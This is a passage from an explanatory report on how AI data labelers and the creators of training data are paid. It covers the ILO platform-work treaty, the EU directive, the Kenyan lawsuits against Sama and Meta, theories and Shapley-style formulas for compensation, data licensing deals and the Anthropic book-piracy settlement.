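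Federal enforcement has weakened. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale on May 9, 2025, the same day another former worker sued the company for wage theft.

### The new treaty on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions write labor standards together. On June 12, 2026, it adopted Convention 193, the first treaty on platform work. The treaty covers online work, including data labeling, as well as driving and deliveries. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom, Argentina and Bangladesh were among those that abstained.

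Article 10 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) deals with pay. It has three parts, and they differ in strength:

| Part | Workers covered | What a state that ratifies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10(1) | All platform workers | Make sure they receive whatever pay is due to them, on time and in full |
| 10(2) | Employees | Make sure they receive at least the minimum wage, if there is one, and compensation for work expenses under national rules |
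| 10(3) | The self-employed | Consider whether to extend the minimum wage to them |

Suppose a self-employed worker's contract promises two cents per photograph, and she labels 100 photographs an hour. Article 10(1) protects the $2 she earns each hour, whether or not that is a fair or sufficient wage. It protects only money she is owed, so if her contract lets a client reject her labels without paying, she may be owed nothing for them. Article 15 does entitle her to ask for a review when an automated system withholds money she is owed.

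Union advisers disagree about how useful Article 10(3) is. Ruwan Subasinghe, legal director of the International Transport Workers Federation, points out that no earlier ILO convention opened the way to a minimum wage for the self-employed. He expects that governments will have to report to ILO experts on what they have done about it, and notes that Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia already extend such protections to some contractors. In Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian drivers and delivery riders, counts the whole article as a loss because negotiators turned a duty to extend the minimum wage into a suggestion. Tripathy's reading better describes what platforms will face in the next few years, because a government can consider extending the minimum wage, decide against it and still comply.

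Employment status therefore matters as much under the treaty as it does in California. Article 9 requires states to classify workers correctly, guided "mainly by the facts" of how they work and get paid. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, reads this as allowing countries to presume that workers are employees. Tripathy worries that platforms will use the phrase "among other elements" in the same article to avoid correct classification.

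The treaty does not mention waiting time, which made the difference between $55 and $190 for the Fresno annotator. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already cover it, because they define working hours as time at the employer's disposal. That argument fits someone who must accept a task within a minute or lose it. It is weaker for someone who leaves a browser tab open while she cooks dinner, and much of the waiting for data tasks falls between these two cases.

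The treaty's definition of a platform also leaves gaps for data work. A digital labor platform must use automated decision-making to organize or facilitate paid work, so De Stefano concludes that a site that only lists jobs doesn't count. An outsourcing company with salaried labelers in an office might not count either, although ordinary labor law should already protect those workers. After consulting unions and employers, states can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers. The treaty also has governments divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, but it doesn't mention the AI developer that buys the labels. An annotator might therefore have a claim only against the vendor, even if the developer paid too little for the vendor to offer a decent wage.

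Under Article 19, the terms of online work should "preferably" follow the law of the country where the person works. An annotator in Nairobi would then be owed Kenya's minimum wage rather than California's. But under the article, states should also take account of the contract, which the platform writes.

The treaty does not bind any state yet. It takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it could not have taken effect before June 2027 even if two had ratified it on the day of the vote. Delegates also ran out of time to finish the detailed guidance meant to accompany it.

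A low minimum wage limits the treaty's effect even where the treaty applies in full. Most of the Kenyan workers in WageIndicator's survey already earned at least the minimum, so enforcing it wouldn't raise their pay.

### Europe's presumption of employment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires national law to presume that a worker is an employee when the facts point to direction and control by a platform, unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. It applies to work done in the EU even if the platform has its headquarters elsewhere, and it covers online tasks if the platform uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

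A labeler in Lisbon who works for an American platform could therefore use its time limits and screenshots as evidence that she is an employee. If she succeeds, she gets Portugal's minimum wage, because the directive doesn't set one of its own. In countries without a legal minimum, such as Denmark and Sweden, her pay would depend on collective agreements. What counts as control also depends partly on national law, so people doing identical tasks in two countries may have different rights.

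To prove underpayment, a worker also needs records of her hours, and platforms hold most of them. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier under EU data protection law, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints allege third-party tracking, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data. Scale AI, which runs Outlier, says it discloses its practices and gets workers' consent. A platform that ignores data requests would also make wage claims harder to prove.

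### Unions and strikes

Data workers who bargain together can ask for more than the legal minimum. But they need an employer to bargain with, and labelers who work task by task for foreign platforms often don't have one nearby. Kenya's Data Labelers Association has been signing up members anyway. Koebler lists the association's demands as better pay and benefits, better mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Competition law in many countries can also treat self-employed workers who agree on prices as a cartel. Convention 193 requires states to respect collective bargaining for platform workers whatever their employment status.

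Employees of outsourcing companies can more easily identify an employer to bargain with. In January 2026, workers at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. But workers who speak up can risk their jobs. Media reports in September 2025 said that GlobalLogic, an American contractor, had fired people who worked on Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about low pay and working conditions.

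A vendor can agree to a raise and then lose the client that pays for it, as Appen did when Google ended its contract. Clients also leave for reasons unrelated to wages. After Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale in June 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about Google's plans. Silva reports that Google had brought in about $150 million, or 20% of Scale's revenue. A month later, Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. A union contract with Scale would not have brought Google back, so workers who want a lasting deal need the developer to take part in the bargaining too.

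### The Kenyan cases against Sama and Meta

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi have been trying to hold Meta responsible through the courts. They worked for Sama, a Meta contractor that also labeled data for the company. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes the first case, which Daniel Motaung, a South African former moderator, brought against Sama and Meta.

A larger group, reported to number between 184 and 187 workers, sued over its dismissal. According to eNCA, the workers also say their salaries didn't account for the risks of the job or the damage to their mental health. This is a claim for the extra pay that economists would expect disturbing work to earn. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it isn't based in Kenya. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and let the case go ahead.

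Former Meta content moderators in Kenya are seeking $1.6 billion, or about $8.6 million for each of 187 people, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. In a newer suit, 30 former workers are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or roughly $920,000 each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Both amounts are far more than anyone could have lost in wages, so the claims must rest almost entirely on injury and punishment. The ninefold difference per person suggests that neither group is using a settled formula.

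Mediation in the larger case failed in 2023. In February 2026 the labor court postponed a ruling, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said the delay was holding up progress toward a trial. In April the court ruled for 187 moderators, according to Ground News' *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). Since the delay had been holding up a trial, the ruling probably allowed the case to move toward one and did not award compensation.

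On April 16, Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Workers who win against Sama may now find little left to collect, which makes the ruling that they can sue Meta much more valuable.

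### The case against binding rules

Employers' first argument is that rigid rules would destroy the flexibility people like about the work. During the ILO negotiations, they opposed rules that would automatically turn contractors into employees, saying this would undermine their business model. The argument has some merit, since even the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that workers value flexibility. But employers can let employees choose their hours, and a minimum wage for time worked doesn't require fixed shifts. Paying for waiting time is harder to combine with complete freedom over hours, because a platform that pays people to wait will want to limit how many are waiting.

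A more serious argument is that the work will move elsewhere. Kenyan politicians took this possibility seriously. In a petition described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 35 tech workers said the president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They also said the parliamentary majority leader had confirmed that technology companies were threatening to withdraw investment unless a bill passed. The workers challenged the bill, arguing that the Senate had failed to consult the public.

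The jobs lost when Sama collapsed mattered, as the randomized trial in Nairobi showed, but we can't tell from the collapse how many jobs a wage rule would eliminate. Sama blamed lawsuits, which seems to support the politicians' fears. But Meta left after newspapers reported that Sama's annotators were viewing intimate footage recorded by people wearing Meta's smart glasses, including bathroom visits and bank cards, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta could have left to escape labor claims, bad publicity or both.

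In the monopsony example, where an hour of work was worth $30, a $25 minimum wage increased employment and left the vendor with $750 a week, but only because the vendor couldn't move the work elsewhere. Suppose it could get 100 hours a week done abroad for $21 each, including the cost of moving, and the client wants the whole project in one country. The vendor would make $900 a week abroad, so a $25 minimum would drive it out and the local workers would lose their jobs. With a $23 minimum, it would hire 130 hours a week at home and make $910, so it would stay.

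A country can raise pay on its own up to a point, and the limit depends on how cheaply the work could be done elsewhere. The limit is low for drawing boxes around cars in images and much higher for a California lawyer checking answers about California law. If other countries adopted the same minimum wage, vendors would gain nothing by moving there, which is a good argument for an international treaty. Convention 193 can't do this by itself, because it leaves each country to set its own minimum wage.

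## Why people might be owed for existing data, and how much

No minimum wage law or union contract covers the nurse's old blog post on dressing a burn, because nobody hired her to write it. If an AI company owes her something for the post, it must be for another reason. People who think companies owe such payments usually point to the work that went into the data, the company's profit from it, the harm AI does to the people who made the data, or the fact that nobody asked their permission. These arguments support different payments to different people, and under some of them the nurse would get nothing.

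### The fruits of labor

The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people own their labor and therefore have a claim to what they make with it. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) traces creative workers' right to consent and seek payment to this idea. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) applies Locke's argument to AI image generators and concludes that they involve an unethical kind of labor theft.

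Locke wrote about things like apples, which the owner loses when a thief takes them. Data is non-rival, so a nurse who writes a post still has it after a developer copies it. She may have lost a fee for the copy, so a Lockean argument for paying her depends on whether anyone still owes her for the work.

Often nobody owes people anything for existing data. A newspaper reporter got a salary for writing an article, and the publisher owns it. A man who spent ten years answering questions on a gardening forum wasn't paid, but he didn't want money. These are good reasons not to pay these two for their data, but neither applies to a freelance illustrator who posts samples online to attract clients. Nobody paid her for the samples, and she didn't mean them as a gift, since she was advertising work she hoped to sell.

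### Unjust enrichment

Under the law of unjust enrichment, courts sometimes make people pay for a benefit they received, even if they had no contract and did nothing wrong. In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025) propose applying this law to AI training.

They give the example of a doctor, Alice, who treats Bob after he faints in the street. Bob never agreed to pay, but he owes her the normal fee. By contrast, a homeowner who puts up security cameras can't bill the neighbors, even though the cameras protect them too. He knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking for money, so the law treats him as having waived payment. It doesn't treat Alice that way, because she had no time to ask and doctors don't usually work for free.

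Whether AI companies owe writers depends on whether the writers waived payment by publishing. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think they didn't, because third parties put some of the works online, professionals are unlikely to have volunteered their work to train a machine that could replace them, and people who published before generative AI existed couldn't have agreed to a use nobody had foreseen.

The argument from foresight is convincing for a post from 2013 but weaker for more recent ones, because anyone who publishes openly in 2026 can expect AI companies to copy their work. Someone who posts anyway looks more like the homeowner with the cameras, unless she can't realistically stay offline. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, points out that Meta trains AI on public Instagram posts and that many artists can't leave Instagram without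 losing their audience.

The theory also excludes many contributors. Bob would owe nothing to a passerby with no medical training who saved him, because courts assume that amateurs volunteer. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept the same result for personal blogs, partly to keep the cost of claims manageable. The illustrator could recover a fee, but the nurse and the gardener probably couldn't.

Bob owes Alice her fee, not the value of his life, and he owes it even if the treatment fails. Aquinas's rule for the stranded traveler was much the same. For AI training, this means a court would estimate the fee that the writer and the company would have agreed on, and wouldn't have to trace how each work affected the model. That fee can't be so high that the company would have given up on training.

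Estimating the price people would have agreed to is easier for doctors, who have customary fees. A writer bargaining alone with a company that has millions of other texts would get almost nothing, while all writers bargaining together could demand a large part of what the model is worth. The law of unjust enrichment doesn't settle which of these hypothetical negotiations a court should use.

*No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) offers another measure, the licensing costs that developers avoided. It argues that deleting the files after training doesn't cancel the debt, because the model keeps what it gained from them. The licensing measure works for novels and news archives, which have a market price, but there was never a market for old forum posts.

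### Damage from a competing product

Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, worry that artists with a distinctive style may be unable to sell new work once a machine can produce cheap substitutes. Websites have already lost readers. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared, and a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries diverted visitors from the publishers whose articles they summarized.

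Ordinary competition also takes customers away, and we don't usually think the winner owes the loser anything. The harm also doesn't depend on whose data was used. An illustrator whose drawings no developer ever copied can lose the same commissions as one whose drawings are in the training set, while a gardener whose data is in the training set may lose nothing. Harm is therefore a better reason to help displaced workers in general than to pay contributors. The exceptions are cases where a model's output replaces a particular person's work, such as an imitation of one artist's style or a summary of one publisher's article.

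Another reply is that AI benefits nearly everyone, including the people who supplied its data. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) considers a comparison between AI companies and fertilizer companies, whose product makes other people's fields more productive. The gardener may get free medical and legal advice worth more to him than his old posts. But a badly paid annotator can use ChatGPT too, and few people would say this settles what her employer owes her.

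Paying creators for training data may not prevent AI from displacing them, and can even make displacement worse. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI-generated content trained on both. Suppose it costs the weaker creator $100 a month to stay on the platform. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it has to keep creators' prices low enough for her to earn $100 from sales, because otherwise she would leave and take her data. If her share of AI revenue covers the $100, the platform no longer needs her to sell anything, so it raises the price of creators' work and all her customers switch to AI.

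In the model, paying creators makes the AI no better or cheaper. Both creators end up with more money, but consumers are worse off. A photographer who mainly wants an income would welcome this, but one who wants people to buy her photographs would not. The result depends on the platform losing the data of creators who leave, so it fits stock photo sites better than a developer that already has a copy of the web.

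In Dai and colleagues' model, people rely more on AI as it improves, so their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes later models worse. Paying for original work could prevent this, but only if the money goes to people who are still deciding whether to create. The nurse has already written her post, so paying her for it now would not produce new writing, except perhaps by persuading others that they will be paid too.

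### Learning without asking

The usual answer to complaints about consent is that people learn from each other's work all the time without permission. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, support paying contributors but state this objection well. If a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's products much faster, and gets a raise, nobody thinks she owes the blogger part of the raise.

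Philosophers have looked for a difference between an engineer who learns from others' work and a machine trained on it. Bozenhard discusses two proposals by James McIntyre. One is that a right to freedom of thought protects human learning and doesn't extend to AI. The other compares websites to art galleries, which can ban photography while letting visitors look. Bozenhard objects that the gallery argument gives power to the site's owner, and most artists have little influence over galleries or platforms.

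Bozenhard's own answer is that people, unlike models, are responsible for how they use others' work. We can blame a plagiarist, praise a novelist for reworking Homer, and ask either for reasons. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that anyone should be paid. The people who build the model can also give reasons and accept blame, and Bozenhard leaves open what property right would follow from his idea.

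Scale seems to matter more. The Rust blogger wrote for readers like the engineer, who can do only one job at a time. A model can answer the same question for everyone who would otherwise have visited the blog. But this difference matters because the model can replace the blog, so it supports a claim to compensation for harm, not for lack of consent.

Someone who wouldn't have agreed at any price has lost the power to refuse, and she may not care about a small check. Legal scholars distinguish property rules, which let the owner refuse or name a price, from liability rules, which let others use the thing and pay what a court decides. The importance of consent supports a property rule, but Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan prefer a liability rule because no company could negotiate with millions of writers.

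### Data as labor

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), a group of economists and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier propose treating data as a kind of work. They argue that companies treat user data as capital the companies created by observing willing people. In their view, this ignores the users' part in producing the data, gives them little incentive to supply good data, and leaves most of the gains with the companies.

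In *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl give everyday examples of data labor, such as tagging a friend in a photo, asking Alexa to skip a song or reviewing a barbershop. They describe the large platforms as monopsony buyers that keep the price of data low and use less of it than society would want. Their remedies include competition, data labor unions that could strike and certify quality, and possibly a minimum data wage. They also hope data work could provide income and a sense of purpose as other jobs disappear.

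The opposing view is that data is a by-product that belongs to whoever collects it. *Are Data Subjects Investors?* cites *Haslem v. Lockwood*, a Connecticut case from 1871. Haslem had raked horse manure on a public road into heaps, and Lockwood took it before Haslem could return for it. The court sided with Haslem because the horses' owners had abandoned the manure and his raking had made it worth something. If the record of a skipped song is like that manure, the listener has no more claim to it than the horses' owners had to the manure. The same work describes the conventional view that users are consumers who disclose data in exchange for services. On that view, the company owes them a good service, not a wage.

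The view that data is a by-product is convincing for skipped songs, since skipping takes no effort and people would do it anyway. It is much less convincing for a careful answer on a forum, which someone had to work to write.

In *Is Data Labor?*, the philosopher Julian Jonker finds that posting and browsing don't usually fit our everyday idea of work as something effortful and important, which explains why calling them labor can sound silly. But labor law exists mainly because workers bargain from a weak position, and so do users of big platforms. He concludes that this resemblance is a good reason to explore data unions and data strikes.

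But a strike works by withholding something, and the nurse can't withhold a post that developers copied years ago. The data-as-labor theory therefore fits her future ChatGPT conversations better than her old blog. It is also mainly about who should bargain, rather than how much they should get.

### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel base their amount on what it would cost to pay people to write the same quantity of text. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 2,000-word blog post then costs about $4 and a 70,000-word novel $150. These estimates are deliberately low. The method puts the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

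Even so, the totals are huge. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the training text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. GPT-6 Astra's text is equivalent to at least 100 million novels, which would cost at least $15 billion at $150 each. Of the ten companies that Kandpal and Raffel examined, eight would have had to spend more than 10% of a year's revenue on the text, and three more than a full year's revenue.

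But nobody would buy the text at its replacement cost. Developers use so much of it because it is free, and if they had to pay for every word, they would use less and choose more carefully. Replacement cost is therefore more useful as evidence of how much work went into the data than as an estimate of what developers owe.

### Three writers and one model

Other rules base compensation on what the data adds to the model. Suppose three writers' work could be used to train a model. The model is worth 0 with none of their work, 60 with one writer's, and 100 with two or all three writers', because any two cover the subject fully.

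A writer's marginal contribution is the value that would be lost if only she left. If a model trained on three writers' work is worth 100, and it would still be worth 100 with any two of them, each writer's marginal contribution is 0. A company that paid each writer her marginal contribution would therefore pay them nothing, even though it would have no product without them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this by having the writers join one at a time. The first to join adds 60, the second adds 40 and the third adds nothing. Each writer is equally likely to come first, second or third, so on average she adds (60 + 40 + 0)/3, or about 33.3.

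For any number of contributors n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

Here φᵢ is contributor i's share, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves her out, including the empty group. V(S) is the value of a model trained on that group's data, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The first bracket is the chance that exactly that group joined before her, and the second is what she adds by joining. For the three writers, the first bracket is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each of the two groups of one, and 1/3 for the group of two. Her share is 60/3 + 40/6 + 40/6 + 0, which is again 33.3.

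*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the properties that make the method attractive: the shares add up to the full value, people who contribute equally get equal shares, anyone who adds nothing gets nothing, and shares for separate tasks can be added together.

Because the shares add up to the full value, counting only the three writers as contributors leaves nothing for the developer, who supplied the computers and engineers. The formula can also count the developer as a fourth contributor, without whom the model is worth 0. The developer then has an equal chance of joining after zero, one, two or three writers, so its share is (0 + 60 + 100 + 100)/4, or 65, and each writer gets about 11.7. A writer's share is 33.3 or 11.7 depending on who counts as a contributor, which a court or legislature would have to decide first.

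Calculating exact Shapley values for n contributors takes a separate model for every possible group of them, or 2ⁿ models. Three writers need eight models, including one for the empty group. Twenty need about a million, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes a shortcut that uses small stand-in models and averages over 64 random orders of adding contributors. Each order still involves one model per contributor, so a million contributors could require up to 64 million training runs.

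The shortcut is realistic for about 100 large sources, such as publishers and websites, but somebody then has to divide each source's share among its authors. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) avoids retraining by using another model to predict the values, but only for supervised tasks, where each example has a known right answer. It also notes that V is hard to define for models that generate text or images. Defining V as a model's accuracy, its revenue or its benefit to the public would give the nurse a different share in each case.

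### What attribution methods can estimate

Researchers have developed ways to link a model's answers to its training data with less computation. The best known are influence functions, which estimate how an answer would change if one training text were missing, without retraining the model. Each text shifts the model's parameters during training. If that shift would also make an answer more likely, the text gets a high score for that answer.

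*Under the Influence* (2026) tested these methods on the pretraining data of language models. On average, high-scoring texts were relevant to the model's behavior, but they didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for, and the results varied with the method and model size. These scores may be good enough for investigating an error, but they would be a poor basis for deciding someone's pay.

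The most direct way to measure a text's effect on a model is to remove the text, train again and see what changes. *dattri-LLM* (2026) did this for models with up to 7 billion parameters, removing 50 texts one at a time from a set of 512. The set had about 65,000 tokens in total, less than one novel. Nobody can do the same at the scale of GPT-6 Astra, whose training text has more than 10 trillion tokens.

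Other research gives more reasons for caution. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the texts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that ordinary keyword search does better than influence-style methods on some tests and worse on others. It also finds that attribution works less well when several texts contain the same information, which is common on the web.

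Payment would also give people a reason to cheat. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) explains that a few unusual texts can dominate the attribution scores, and that both data suppliers and the developers who pay them could manipulate the results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A developer that calculates its own bill would be tempted to choose a method that lowers it.

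Even a perfect influence score would not solve the three writers' problem. It estimates the effect of removing one text, called its marginal contribution, which is 0 for each writer. More accurate scores would help identify irreplaceable data, but they wouldn't show how to pay people whose data overlaps.

Attribution can still be useful in narrower markets. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes that a music creator's contract with an AI platform should depend on how accurately the platform can trace songs to her catalog. A platform might pay royalties where tracing works well and a fixed fee where it doesn't.

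### A few dollars a year

OpenAI had more than $3.5 billion in revenue in 2024, according to *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026). Nobody knows how many people's work is in its training data. Developers have collected text, images and video from the public web for more than a decade, so a billion people is a plausible guess, and 100 million is probably low.

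If OpenAI had divided all of its 2024 revenue equally among a billion people, each would have received $3.50. But the company also has to pay for computers and staff, so a tenth of revenue is a more realistic share. AI revenue has grown since 2024, so the table also shows what happens if it is ten or a hundred times as large:

| Annual revenue | Paid out at 10% | Each of 1 billion people | Each of 100 million people |
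|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | $350 million | $0.35 | $3.50 |
| $35 billion | $3.5 billion | $3.50 | $35 |
| $350 billion | $35 billion | $35 | $350 |

Dividing the money by length would favor prolific writers, but not by much. Spread over 10 trillion tokens, $350 million comes to about $3.50 a year for a novel and 10 cents for the nurse's post. At ten times the revenue, her post would earn $1 a year. Finding her, checking that she wrote it and sending the money would probably cost more than that, which is one reason some reformers prefer equal payments that don't depend on who wrote what.

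These averages don't reflect the large differences between contributors. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* argues that a model's performance depends disproportionately on a small amount of high-quality material, such as professional journalism and curated books. If half of a $350 million fund went to 100,000 professional authors, each would get $1,750 a year, and the other billion people would each get about 18 cents.

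### Rare data and common data

Suppose the three writers all write about growing tomatoes, and a botanist has the only records of certain alpine plants. Her records add 20 to the model's value whoever else takes part, so the model is worth 120. Now suppose that 1,000 people write about tomatoes instead of three, and that any two of them are still enough. Leaving out the developer's share, the rules give:

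| Rule | Botanist | Each of 3 tomato writers | Each of 1,000 tomato writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 33.3 | 0.10 |
| Equal shares | 30 with 3 writers, 0.12 with 1,000 | 30 | 0.12 |

Paying by marginal contribution would reward only the botanist. The Shapley value gives her 20 whether there are three tomato writers or 1,000, because her data is worth the same in both cases. The tomato writers split 100, so each gets about 33 if there are three of them and 0.1 if there are 1,000. Equal shares ignore rarity, so the botanist would get almost nothing in a large group.

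In a real market, the botanist might not get her 20. Dai and colleagues find that when creators sell individually to a powerful AI company, the company underpays all of them, and the most original creators by the most. This "originality penalty" arises because the company prefers representative data, which is more informative about what most other people write. They propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all the creators and pay each according to her contribution, using weights inspired by a relative of the Shapley value. But they assume that the intermediary has full information, including what each creator contributes, which current attribution methods can't determine for the web.

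For common data, paying each person her marginal contribution would favor the developer, who would pay 20 to the botanist and nothing to the tomato writers for a model worth 120. Any one of the 1,000 writers could withdraw her data without reducing the model's value, but if they all did, it would be worth only 20. Their claim to the other 100 is therefore much stronger as a group than as individuals, and a single payment to the gardening forum where they wrote would reflect that better than 1,000 payments of 0.10.

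## What licenses and court settlements pay authors

When an AI company pays for forum posts, it pays the owner of the forum. Google pays Reddit, a website of discussion forums, $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. Jia and colleagues valued Reddit's data licenses at $203 million by early 2024, and the people who wrote the posts received none of it.

Reddit earns some of its fee by storing the posts and giving Google one seller to deal with instead of millions. If it passed on the whole fee to 100 million users, each would get 60 cents a year. This defense of keeping the fee is weaker when the creators are few and easy to find, as at a newspaper or book publisher.

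### Who gets the money from a license

Most deals, like Reddit's, pay a go-between and not the people who created the work. Of the 24 large deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, seven paid the original creators. The other 17 paid only a go-between, such as News Corp, whose journalists wrote the articles, or Wiley, which publishes academic research. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly known deals, and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data.

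Companies keep most of these contracts private, so some sellers may be sharing money without announcing it. Jia and colleagues found no public price for 57 of the 73 deals. Fifteen deals without revenue sharing total at least $677.3 million, while only one of the six revenue-sharing deals has a known amount, $2,500.

| Seller | What AI companies pay | What the creators get |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | $60 million a year from Google | Nothing |
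| News Corp | More than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Nothing beyond journalists' salaries |
| *Le Monde* | Undisclosed | 25%, shared among journalists |
| HarperCollins | $5,000 a book | $2,500 a book |
| Shutterstock | Several licenses worth at least $10 million each | A share of revenue, through a Contributor Fund |

HarperCollins can pay an author $2,500 for a book because each book has a known author and a contract. The payment is about 17 times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel estimated it would cost to have someone write a novel's worth of text at minimum wage. It is a flat amount, so it doesn't depend on how much the book improves the model.

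*Le Monde* had already paid its journalists salaries for their articles and could have kept all the licensing revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit union pressure for the journalists' 25% share. If a newspaper sold its archive for €10 million and 500 journalists split a quarter of that equally, each would get €5,000. The union and the newspaper could agree on a percentage without measuring what any article was worth to the buyer.

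Shutterstock, a stock photo company, sells AI developers large collections of pictures by many freelance photographers and passes some of the money on to them through a fund. It also offers its customers an AI image generator trained on the same photographs, so it both pays the photographers and competes with them.

Go-betweens dominate this market partly because individual creators have too little material to interest a large laboratory. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe a "verification paradox", in which buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but can copy it once they do. A famous publisher can get around this with its reputation and lawyers, but a photographer who emails her portfolio to a developer has already handed over the work she wanted to sell.

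Buyers are also concentrated. OpenAI bought the data in 24 of the 73 deals, and many news publishers accepted a lump sum, with no public sign that payments will rise as the developer earns more. When a seller has one large buyer, the license fee is no better evidence of what the data is worth than a wage is of what work is worth when one employer dominates the labor market.

### The Anthropic settlement

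The largest payment to authors so far came from a lawsuit over books Anthropic used to train its chatbot, Claude. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

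The authors are therefore being paid for the piracy, not the training. Alsup also accepted Anthropic's other method, buying printed books and scanning them. If the company had bought a used copy of every book, the authors would have received nothing.

American law explains the size of the settlement better than any theory of what authors contributed. A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the copying was willful, without proof that the owner lost money. The settlement covers 482,460 works, with a bestseller counting the same as an obscure monograph. Anthropic would have owed between about $362 million and about $72 billion for that many works, and the two sides settled on roughly four times the lower figure.

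To be eligible for the settlement, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded the book, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a post on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. These conditions excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had taken. Some lost the money because their publishers had never registered their copyrights, although their contracts required it, as Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports.

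The amount per book also depended on how many owners filed claims. With 54% of the works claimed, each would have earned about $4,876, according to the *Anthropic Settlement Update* from the Authors Guild, the main American writers' organization. Late claims raised the share to 91%, or about 439,000 works. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* puts legal fees at about $101.5 million, and the lawyers had asked for another $21 million for expenses. Subtracting both from the $1.5 billion leaves around $3,140 per claimed work.

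The lawyers received just under 7% of the settlement, while lawyers in such cases usually take 25% to 35%. At 25%, the payment for each work would have been about $620 lower.

Authors usually share the payment with their publisher, and each gets half unless they agree on another split, according to Penguin Random House's *Bartz v Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors*. That leaves the author about $1,570. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) describes the reaction from authors as "sour". One reason is that a publisher collects on its whole list, while a typical author has a book or two. Bloomsbury, for example, expected $21 million as its half of the payments for 14,087 titles.

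Some publishers mistakenly claimed 100% of the settlement money and were correcting their claims in September, according to the Authors Guild. A textbook authors' association complained to the judge in October that the process for resolving claim disputes was confusing and favored publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026).

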